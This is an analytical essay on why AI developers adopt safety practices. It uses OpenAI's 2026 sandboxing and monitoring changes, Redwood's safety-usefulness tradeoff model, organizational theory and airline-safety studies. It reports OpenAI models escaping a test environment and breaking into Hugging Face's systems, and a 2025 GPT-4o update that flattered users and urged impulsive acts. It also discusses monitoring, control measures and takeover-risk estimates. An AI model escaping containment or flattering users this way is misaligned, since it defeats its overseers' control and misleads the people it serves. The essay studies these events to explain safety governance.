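# How Safety Practices Get Adopted Inside Large AI Developers

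## What adopting a safety practice means, and who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build large AI models use various techniques to keep those models from doing harm. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities before release, run it in isolated computing environments, and watch its behavior with automated monitors. These companies know of more such techniques than they use. A company may leave a technique unused or partly used for years, then make it compulsory within weeks.

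OpenAI went through a change of this kind in the summer of 2026. Programmers have for decades run untrusted code inside a sandbox, an environment with little or no access to anything outside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, already listed sandboxed model execution "with restricted egress by default" (limits on outgoing network traffic) among the company's measures for protecting unreleased models. Later, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Over the following weeks, OpenAI wrote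 stricter isolation requirements and began applying them, at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Another cause, besides the incident, was OpenAI's early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, a finding the company confirmed on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI stressed to reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The dates are consistent with both causes, since the pause on running code came immediately after the breach, and an extra monitoring rule for Astra followed the company's August 7 assessment of that model. Either way, the company's view of the danger had changed between May and August, while sandboxing as a technique had not improved.

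### Four stages of adoption

A safety practice is a repeatable technique, test, rule or review meant to reduce harm from an AI system. When OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, that was a single decision, not a practice. A standing rule that training halts whenever staff leave a serious alert unanswered would be a practice. Adoption is the process by which a practice becomes routine, and it has four stages: the practice is announced, tried, required, and finally able to stop a release.

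Safety cases for AI training were at the *announced* stage in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to go ahead with. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

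A practice is being *tried* when some staff use it on real work but the company could drop it without breaking a rule. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised such access on September 12, so the practice went from announced to tried in about nine weeks.

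Monitoring reached the *required* stage in August. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at or above a certain capability level. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

The last stage, *able to stop a release*, is separate because a team can be required to run a test and still be free to release the model whatever the result. OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, reached this stage in September 2026. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) said the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short of company standards in those tests. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses to the decision.

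The four labels don't always fit neatly, because one practice can be at different stages in different parts of a company. For example, before August OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its frontier training runs, but not every run that used tools. A written promise to stop is also only an announcement until somebody acts on it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR compared the published policies of twelve developers and found written promises to halt a deployment under certain conditions in nine of them.

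### Who takes part

Research teams train the models and use much of the computing power. Product teams turn models into paid services. Security teams protect the company's systems, and safety teams test models, build safeguards and watch for misuse. Several teams share some decisions. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

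More senior people make release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on models with dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the company puts it. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the committee is satisfied, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

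The September guidelines on safety cases would spread that power more widely. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the training run, which would make them harder to overrule than an advisory group that leadership can bypass. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

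Company documents establish all of these bodies and powers, along with a number of posts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness (the work of assessing catastrophic risks), the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel to propose changes to it. It also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for European purposes. The Preparedness Framework's list of decision-makers does not include product teams, though a release is largely their work.

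Information about who fills the posts, whom they report to and how many people work for them comes mostly from press reports. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, drawing on a story in The Information, identified the person who ran the Preparedness team from day to day. In July 2026, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team that same month, two months after a company document named a Head of Preparedness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recorded that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

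### Deciding with limited time and knowledge

The political scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how people in such posts make decisions. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he argued that real decisions fall short of full rationality in at least three ways. People have only partial knowledge of each option's consequences. They must imagine how much they will care about consequences they have not yet experienced, and they do this badly. And they consider only a few of the available options. This condition, in which people try to choose well but have limited time, information and attention, is called bounded rationality.

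All three limits apply to AI developers. OpenAI's knowledge of its models is fragmentary, and it treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do because users may later draw out more. The second limit applied when OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework and had to judge the severity of harms that nobody had experienced. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The third limit applies when a team is under deadline, because it will think of the safeguards it has used before.

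People in this position tend to satisfice, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Simon used the word in the introduction to the book's second edition in 1957. In an example with invented numbers, a team must stop models in training from reaching the internet without permission. It wants a safeguard that blocks at least 90 percent of simulated break-outs and adds no more than 10 percent to computing costs. Each test takes a week, and the team starts with what it knows best.

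| Week | Safeguard | Break-outs blocked | Added computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmer instructions to the model | 40% | 0% | Fails |
| 2 | Daily review of logs by staff | 70% | 1% | Fails |
| 3 | A short list of permitted sites | 92% | 4% | Passes; the team stops |
| 4 | A separate sandbox for each run | 99% | 5% | Team never tests it |
| 5 | A second model that checks every action | 97% | 20% | Team never tests it |

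The team adopts the list of permitted sites. The sandbox would have let through one break-out in a hundred instead of eight, for one more percentage point of cost. If the team had started from the bottom of the table, it would have rejected the second model as too expensive and then adopted the sandbox. With the same facts and the same standard, the result depends on the order in which the team considers the options. It also depends on how high the team sets the standard, which organization theorists call the aspiration level. If the standard had been 95 percent, the team would have gone on to the sandbox.

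Stopping early can be reasonable, though. Suppose models attempt ten break-outs a week and nothing blocks them until testing ends. The team that stops after three weeks has 30 break-outs by then and 0.8 a week afterward, for a total of 31.6 by the end of week five. A team that tests all five safeguards first has 50 by the end of week five and 0.1 a week afterward. That team then closes the gap of 18.4 by 0.7 a week, so it takes about another 26 weeks to catch up. The best course would be to install the list of permitted sites and keep testing, which the team is free to do. Satisficing does harm when the team, having found a safeguard that passes, moves on to other work instead.

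The Preparedness Framework has the same form. Staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and the Safety Advisory Group may recommend deployment once it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. No one has to show that a better safeguard was unavailable. A company probably could not follow any other rule, because the search for the best safeguard could go on indefinitely.

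### A company with several minds

So far the example has treated the team as one person. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described the large company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, each group with its own information and priorities. In their account, the company's goals are compromises that these groups negotiate, and the company tries to do acceptably well on each goal instead of maximizing any one. Cyert and March considered commercial goals (production, inventory, sales, market share and profit), so applying their theory to an AI developer means adding safety to the list.

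Decisions about computing power show the coalition at work. If monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the runs it covers, a safety team will see that as necessary for knowing what the models are doing, while a research team will see experiments it cannot run. They can both be acting in good faith, since, as Simon observed, people come to judge options by the consequences for the group they identify with. Cyert and March add that companies usually hold some slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to keep every group in the coalition. Slack lets a company give the safety team computing power without taking it from anyone else, but when computing power is short, the safety team's share has to come from another team.

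OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. The team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said the team had been struggling for computing power, and the company dissolved it after its leaders left. Lawfare thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Another possible explanation, based on the coalition view, is that senior people made the pledge sincerely but the safety team lost later bargaining over the actual allocation. The public facts fit both explanations, and only records of how OpenAI divided up its computing power could distinguish between them.

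### The evidence available

Such records seldom become public. Most of what outsiders know comes from people with an interest in how events are described, including the companies, which write their own post-mortems (accounts of what went wrong in an incident) and choose what to include. Admissions that make a company look bad deserve more trust than praise of its own safeguards. OpenAI made such an admission when it said that its earlier monitoring had not covered all runs with tools.

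Leaks reveal things that companies would rather not publish, but readers can rarely check them, as the dispute over the Preparedness team shows. Former employees saw events directly and speak under their own names. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and blamed the company's culture, especially its rush from one launch to the next, more than any missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also included the company's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. However, people who leave in protest have disproportionately lost an argument, while those who won tend to stay and publish little about how they did it.

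It is fairly safe to believe that OpenAI wrote important rules during an emergency. The best evidence is that the company and its critics agree on this, though neither had a reason to help the other's case. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they dispute the grounds for their dismissal, describe colleagues as afraid to speak, and write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". In its August account, OpenAI describes defining new security requirements in the weeks after the incident.

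Outside studies are few, and they mostly compare documents. METR's survey of twelve policies, for example, covers what companies have promised, not what their staff do. The detailed evidence is also mostly about OpenAI, which had the most visible incident and the most public departures. Axios reported that Anthropic says its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may be right, but it is judging its own safeguards, and no record as detailed as OpenAI's is available for comparison.

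## Choosing by cost and benefit

The simplest explanation of why a developer uses one safety practice and not another is that its managers compared the two and chose the better tradeoff. Safeguards take computing power and staff time from other work and slow it down, so a company in a race cannot adopt all of them. On this account, it adopts the practices that add the most safety for the least loss of usefulness. This means considering all the safeguards, unlike a satisficing team, which stops at the first one that passes.

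This explanation fits much of what OpenAI did in 2026, such as requiring costly monitoring only for its more capable models and tightening isolation once the danger of cyberattacks looked greater. A manager weighing costs against benefits would have done both, so we don't need to assume that anyone had been careless or confused beforehand.

### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) sets out this view most fully. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI control, methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In the paper's framework, a developer can deploy an AI system in many ways, each with some level of safety and some level of usefulness. Some of these are bad choices because another option is safer and just as useful. The remaining options form the frontier. How far along the frontier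 a developer goes depends on its safety budget, the usefulness it is willing or able to give up.

One way to measure usefulness is to compare how fast the developer progresses with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its own models. Suppose a developer will give up 5 percent of its speed and has four practices to choose from, whose effects on risk add up. The numbers for these practices are invented.

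| Practice | Cut in yearly chance of a serious accident (percentage points) | Speed lost | Cut per 1% of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox for each training run | 2.0 | 1% | 2.0 |
| An automated monitor | 3.0 | 2% | 1.5 |
| Staff approval of risky actions | 4.0 | 8% | 0.5 |
| An outside review before release | 0.5 | 2% | 0.25 |

Working down the last column, the developer adopts the sandbox and the monitor. Staff approval would exceed the budget, so the developer uses what is left for the outside review. These choices lower the chance of an accident by 5.5 points. People who want more safety can then improve the technology or persuade the developer to raise its budget. If engineers automate most of the approvals, so that approval slows the developer by 2 percent instead of 8, the developer will adopt it in place of the outside review and cut the risk by 9 points. Raising the budget to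 11 percent achieves the same cut even if approval still slows the developer by 8 percent.

Ranking by the last column is a shortcut that can miss the best combination, because a company can't adopt half a practice. With a budget of 10 percent, the ranking still cuts the risk by 5.5 points, while the monitor and staff approval together would use the whole budget and cut it by 7.

Redwood distinguishes two kinds of company. One is the "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same beliefs and values as the person who wants safety but is forced by circumstances to hurry. For example, it may think it would be disastrous to let a competitor that is a year behind catch up. Such a developer will want the measures in the table with the most benefit for their cost, for its own reasons. Redwood adds that making this developer more capable should lead it to put more resources into safety, provided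 that each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. The effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

In the other case, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the danger, but people who do care have some influence over it, most directly employees who can threaten to quit. If the company agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost and lets those employees choose them, they too will choose the changes that offer the most benefit for their cost. An earlier post, *Ten people on the inside* (2025), describes a hypothetical company where about ten employees are worried about the problem and the company otherwise only claims to care. Those employees would have so little influence that they would have to rely on techniques that cost the company little.

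A developer may respond to better safeguards by taking more risk, which can cancel the gain in safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI lab, which sees how much safety work *S* others have done and then chooses a level of capability *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). If the lab avoids catastrophe, it gains *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. When *k* is 0, capability rises by the same amount as safety work, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37 percent. When *k* is 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises *C* from 1 to 3 and lowers that chance from 61 to 47 percent.

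The result depends on capability having unlimited benefits. In aviation, by contrast, passengers gain only so much from a faster or more reckless flight, and later safety work did make each flight much safer. The model includes no estimate of how large the effect is for AI. But even a developer that calculates perfectly can adopt a safety practice without lowering the risk.

### Buying what satisfies other people

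Redwood also says its model fails when a developer is under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer will then adopt whatever satisfies them. If employees complain without having thought their opinions through, the company will look for the cheapest way to calm them. Outside risk assessors have to make arguments that their own audience finds reasonable, so the company will work on whatever those arguments cover. Legislators have to name measures in advance, choose ones that inspectors can verify, and get them past the company's lobbyists.

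In the invented example, the outside review reduces risk the least of the four practices for the speed it takes away. But it produces a signed report that a regulator can read, while a sandbox is a setting deep in the company's own systems. A developer that wants to show a regulator it is taking care might give up 2 percent of its speed for the review and cut the risk by half a point, even though the monitor would cut it by 3 points for the same loss of speed. In such cases a practice's legibility (how easily outsiders understand it) and verifiability (whether they can check that the company is doing it) may matter more than its safety value.

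A law that capped the total risk would in principle avoid this problem, because the company could meet the cap in the cheapest way. Redwood doubts that such a law would work. It expects companies to run something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a cap. If a company did meet the cap, Redwood would distrust the risk assessment. Those percentages are Redwood's guess, and many people would put them much lower, but even if the risk is lower, a cap would still depend on measuring it accurately.

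Redwood advises rating practices partly by political feasibility and preferring ones that still work when the company is not sincere about them. It favors AI control partly for this reason, since outsiders can check control measures more reliably than whether a model has good intentions. Redwood thinks cases of outside pressure may well matter more than cases of simple compromise, which is a large concession from a proponent of the cost-benefit model.

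### How much safety pays for itself

Customers, courts and regulators could make safety profitable even if nobody in the company cared about it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from this point. Safety research protects a company's brand and prevents harm that would lead to lawsuits or regulation, so the company will fund it until another dollar spent on safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Anyone who does commercially useful safety work, inside the company or outside, therefore changes little, because the company would have paid for it anyway.

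Suppose a company divides $100 million between safety (*S*) and capabilities (*C*), and its commercial benefit is √*S* + 2√*C*, so each extra dollar spent on either brings in less than the one before. It does best by spending $20 million on safety and $80 million on capabilities. If a charity then does $10 million worth of the same safety work for free, the company cuts its own safety spending to $12 million and moves the other $8 million to capabilities, so total safety work rises by $2 million. If, without the charity, a public accident doubled the commercial value of safety, the company would split its money evenly. The essay attributes a shift in this direction to the Hugging Face incident.

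In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds the same substitution in a more detailed model where one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. A firm's safety depends on *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the safety training data it collects itself, *n* is the data the provider collects, and ρ is below 1 because the provider's data fits the firm's tasks less well. Each firm has a target for this sum, beyond which more data costs more than the accidents it would prevent. The firm collects just enough to reach the target, so it collects less as the provider collects more, and collects nothing once the provider's data alone exceeds the target.

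The level of safety in Tsoy's equilibrium may also be lower than would be best for the industry. The provider earns money from safety only through higher access fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately. Tsoy considers errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophes. For dangers that would hurt everyone, *Safety and performance with competing managers* treats safety as a public good. All developers benefit from one developer's caution, so each relies on the others and they all invest too little in safety.

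People disagree about whether AI developers gain anything by focusing on safety. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, an investor's essay from early 2026, calls it an "incorrect assumption" that a focus on safety would matter to users, regulators and investors. The essay came out before that summer's incidents. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic issued in October before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company was still playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic probably did not expect investors to reward those sacrifices. This is weak evidence, since a prospectus is a cautious legal document and investors are only one of the groups that might reward safety.

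The equilibrium argument also requires managers to know roughly how much another dollar spent on safety would earn, and accidents are too rare for anyone to know this well. The essay acknowledges that the adjustment can be delayed and uneven. It compares safety effort to a thermostat. Warning signs make people more aware of risk, so they put in more effort, which reduces the warning signs and then awareness. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the problems people can see, which may be far below what the actual danger requires. The essay also makes exceptions for work aimed specifically at preventing human extinction, which has less commercial value, and for companies that may spend some money on safety for its own sake. With those exceptions, the argument is a fair guide to the direction of commercial pressure, but it cannot be used to predict how much a given company will spend.

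### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Commercial incentives to prevent harm are weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovarik, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic choice. Option A has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to reduce the company's market share by 20 percent. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, it loses 10 percent of that value on average under A and 20 percent under B. A company that followed only its financial interests would choose A.

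Kovarik describes several ways a company could choose A even if every employee would prefer B. The first is selective hiring. Suppose people's estimates of the danger in A are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, and only those who put it below 5 percent are willing to work there. The average estimate inside the company will be 2.5 percent, a quarter of the true figure, even though everyone is sincere. Second, employees who object may expect to be replaced by someone who will comply, so that objecting alone achieves nothing. Third, the facts needed to recognize the danger may be divided among teams that rarely talk. None of this requires a plot, and Kovarik offers the list as proof that such a company is possible, not as a description of a real one.

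In a comment on Kovarik's post, an OpenAI employee went through the list and agreed with only part of it. The employee called selective hiring "very real", since many people who worried about extinction refused to join and others left under stress. Secrecy between teams mattered little, the employee said, because teams in a big company fail to talk to each other anyway. The employee also said that, apart from one complicated case, people didn't really get fired for caring about extinction risk, but felt sidelined and left. This is one person's guess, and it predates OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. But the employee could see the hiring and the departures, and the comment supports the hiring mechanism much better than the others.

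Kovarik's financial premise is less accurate about who is in charge. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning doesn't change shareholders' financial calculation, because their stake cannot fall below zero. But Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special share, according to Mowshowitz, so outside shareholders can't simply make them act on that calculation. Another commenter on Kovarik's post noted that employees often think the risky option is the right one, because if their company went bankrupt, power would pass to a less responsible competitor. Nobody has overridden these employees' preferences. They see themselves as working for Redwood's rushed reasonable developer, and as the commenter says, it is worrying that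 people at so many competing companies believe this about their own employer.

### What corporate researchers publish

The OpenAI employee also said that alignment work got "a huge boost" if its proponents could argue that it would improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a model already on sale. If that is typical, companies' safety research would tend to favor topics with commercial value.

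In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

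The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas of use that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product invites lawsuits. They also blame a concern with existential risk, which draws attention to the model and away from how people use it.

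Some of the numbers fit the commercial explanation. Papers on accuracy, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), made up about 1.6 percent of the companies' output and 0.8 percent of the universities'. Customers notice false answers, so the companies had a reason to work on them. Papers on medical settings, by contrast, made up 0.6 percent of the companies' output and 1.5 percent of the universities'. However, the universities don't sell chatbots, and still only 6 percent of their papers were on any of the high-risk areas. Commercial value can explain the gap between the companies' 4 percent and the universities' 6 percent more easily than it can explain why both figures are so low.

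Published papers are also a poor guide to which practices companies adopt. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although companies use both widely. A company may keep its most valuable safety work private because it is valuable. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about what companies choose to publish, but little evidence about how they choose their safeguards.

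### What to expect if developers choose this way

If developers choose by cost and benefit, they should adopt cheap, effective practices early, often before any accident, and leave expensive ones until the danger is large enough to justify them. Practices should spread when they become cheaper. If a company knew about a cheap, effective practice and left it unused for years, that would be evidence against this explanation.

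A company that chooses by cost and benefit should change its practices after an incident only if it learned something from it. Suppose a sandbox costs $3 million a year and would prevent nine in ten break-outs, each of which would cost the company $100 million. If managers put the yearly chance of a break-out at 2 percent, the sandbox would prevent an average of $1.8 million in losses a year, and they should refuse it. If they raise their estimate to 10 percent, it would prevent $9 million, and they should install it. It should make no difference whether they raised the estimate because of a test result, a convincing warning, a competitor's accident or their own. An accident may also teach them that customers and regulators will react more harshly than they had assumed, which would raise the $100 million estimate.

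Anyone testing these predictions has to estimate a practice's cost without relying on whether the company adopted it. Otherwise, a defender of the explanation can always suppose that an unused practice had some hidden cost or that a wasteful one satisfied somebody.

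## What decision-makers attend to

Managers can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a safeguard only after somebody has told them about it. Much of what employees at a large company know never reaches managers, because senior people have only a few hours a day for reading and meetings. If their attention is scarcer than money or computing power, a company may leave unused an effective practice that needs little of either, without anyone deciding against it.

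### Attention as the scarce resource

In a 1971 essay on organizations in an information-rich world, Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Suppose a release committee sets aside two hours a week for reading, and staff send it 40 reports a week that each take 15 minutes. The committee can read only eight of them. If a safety team sends another report, the committee can read it only by skipping one of those eight.

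Simon concluded that a new unit relieves the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it sends out. Suppose a committee has 40 reports to read, at about 15 minutes each. If a safety team reads 20 of them and condenses them into one, the committee has 21 left, or a little over five hours of reading. That is still too much, and the committee now also depends on the team's judgment about what to leave out.

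Cyert and March used the term "sequential attention to goals" to describe how companies use their limited attention when goals conflict. If the production department wants steady output and the sales department wants whatever customers are ordering this week, a company often satisfies one and then the other, and rarely compares the two demands directly.

For example, a chatbot company might want at least 60 percent of its users to return each day and at most 100 complaints of harm a week. An update would raise the share of returning users from 58 to 61 percent and weekly complaints from 90 to 130. Managers who are worried about usage this month release the update because it meets their usage target. Next month they see too many complaints and withdraw it. If they had considered both goals before the release, they would have weighed a three-point gain in usage against 40 more complaints a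 week, and they might still have released it.

Sequential attention spares the company's departments from having to settle which goal matters more. But the evidence for it comes from simpler settings than an AI developer, which has many goals. Hu (2012) noted in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that studies of how companies divide attention had covered two goals at most.

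William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) explains why managers notice one issue and miss another. Ocasio argued that managers act on the issues and possible answers in front of them, and that these depend on the situation they are in, such as a meeting with a particular agenda and group of people. The company's rules, routines, resources and reporting lines create those situations and so determine which issues its decision-makers consider, a process called attention allocation.

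When the summary page for a launch meeting reports a number for a problem, the problem gets discussed whether or not anyone is worried about it. If staff have discussed a problem only in a chat channel, somebody in the meeting has to bring it up, and the people who know most about it may report to a manager who wasn't invited. Adding the problem to the summary page could therefore change the decision, even though nobody has discovered anything new about the model.

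### How a regulator divided its attention

In *Competition and Beyond*, Sullivan (2010) tested ideas of this kind on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes safety rules for American airlines. The FAA learns from accidents and incidents about both human problems, such as pilot error, and problems with aircraft and equipment. It gives each proposed rule a docket number, so Sullivan could follow rules from proposal to final form between 1983 and 2000.

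When the FAA was deciding which rules to propose, a rise in human problems led to more work on rules about people and less on rules about aircraft, and a rise in aircraft problems had the opposite effect. Once the agency had proposed a rule, new problems of any kind pushed it to finish the rule. HKUST (2011), Sullivan's university at the time, reported in a summary of the study that the likelihood of finalizing a rule went up by 4.4 percent when additional problems arose. The importance of a rule had no significant relation to whether the FAA finished it. Under pressure, the agency turned to less complex rules, such as those with fewer interest groups involved.

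Problems would compete for attention at any agency with a fixed staff, even one that weighs costs and benefits carefully. If pilot errors are increasing, it makes sense to move people onto them. The finding about importance is harder to explain this way, because a careful agency should finish its most important rules first. But new problems had a stronger effect when the airline industry was performing poorly, and Sullivan suggests that the FAA then had more need to show the public that it was working hard. Finishing easy rules quickly may have been a sensible way to do that. Sullivan's results therefore support the limited-attention explanation, but they are also consistent with an agency that deliberately did what would satisfy other people.

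### Airlines close to their profit targets

Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with their accident records. Federal investigators logged 915 accidents in those years, ranging from fatal crashes to a collision with a baggage cart. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and less likely when profits were well above or below it.

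The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline's profits differed from its target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a summary from Madsen's university. If that effect compounds, an airline 30 percent above or below its target would be about 20 percent less likely to have an accident than one exactly on target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. The curve may also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether profits make airlines safer. They had looked for a straight-line relationship, and the slope of a line fitted to Madsen's curve depends on whether most of the airlines in the sample are above or below target.

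There are two slightly different explanations for why an airline would be most dangerous when its profits are near its target. Dawn (2015), a Pakistani newspaper, summarized the result in terms of attention, saying that managers may unconsciously attend less to safety at that point. They have less reason to focus on profits that are far above the target, or so far below it that they have little hope of catching up. Madsen himself, in BYU News, says he thinks people take risks to achieve a goal that is within reach, often without realizing it. He doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to meet a target.

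Managers could also be trading safety for profit deliberately. Suppose they receive a bonus if the airline meets its profit target. Saving $1 million on maintenance would earn them the bonus if the airline were half a million dollars short, but would not affect the bonus if it were $50 million short or $50 million ahead. They would cut maintenance only when profit was near the target, and the accident records would look the same as if they had been distracted.

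Fear of bankruptcy may also make airlines that are doing badly more cautious. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve's study of what airlines did after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55 percent after such an accident, while those with high profits increased them by 29 percent. Gaba and Greve argue that an airline in financial trouble might not survive another scandal, so it replaces aircraft that look unsafe. This would explain why airlines below the target have fewer accidents, but spare money for maintenance seems a likelier reason for fewer accidents among those above it.

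The same article cites good evidence that safety gets worse when an airline's margins are low. This doesn't contradict Madsen, who compared airlines with their own recent past. An airline can have thin margins every year and still be on target.

That comparison is also a weakness, because Madsen did not ask managers what they were aiming for. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A Comparison of Alternative Measures of Organizational Aspirations*, point out that researchers have measured companies' targets in various ways. If "close to target" really means "much like recent years", something else about ordinary years could be raising the accident rate. The pattern in the accidents seems solid, but researchers would need maintenance budgets and meeting minutes to tell distraction from deliberate cuts.

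### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two published accounts come closer to recording how an AI developer made a particular decision. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on May 2, explained what had happened. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times in November, added an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

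Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They gave these to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had hired a company to track usage in early 2023 because Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, wanted it to. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

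| Check before release | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also high-stakes questions such as suicide | Among the best-scoring versions |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it and returned more often |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
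| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | Not part of the process |

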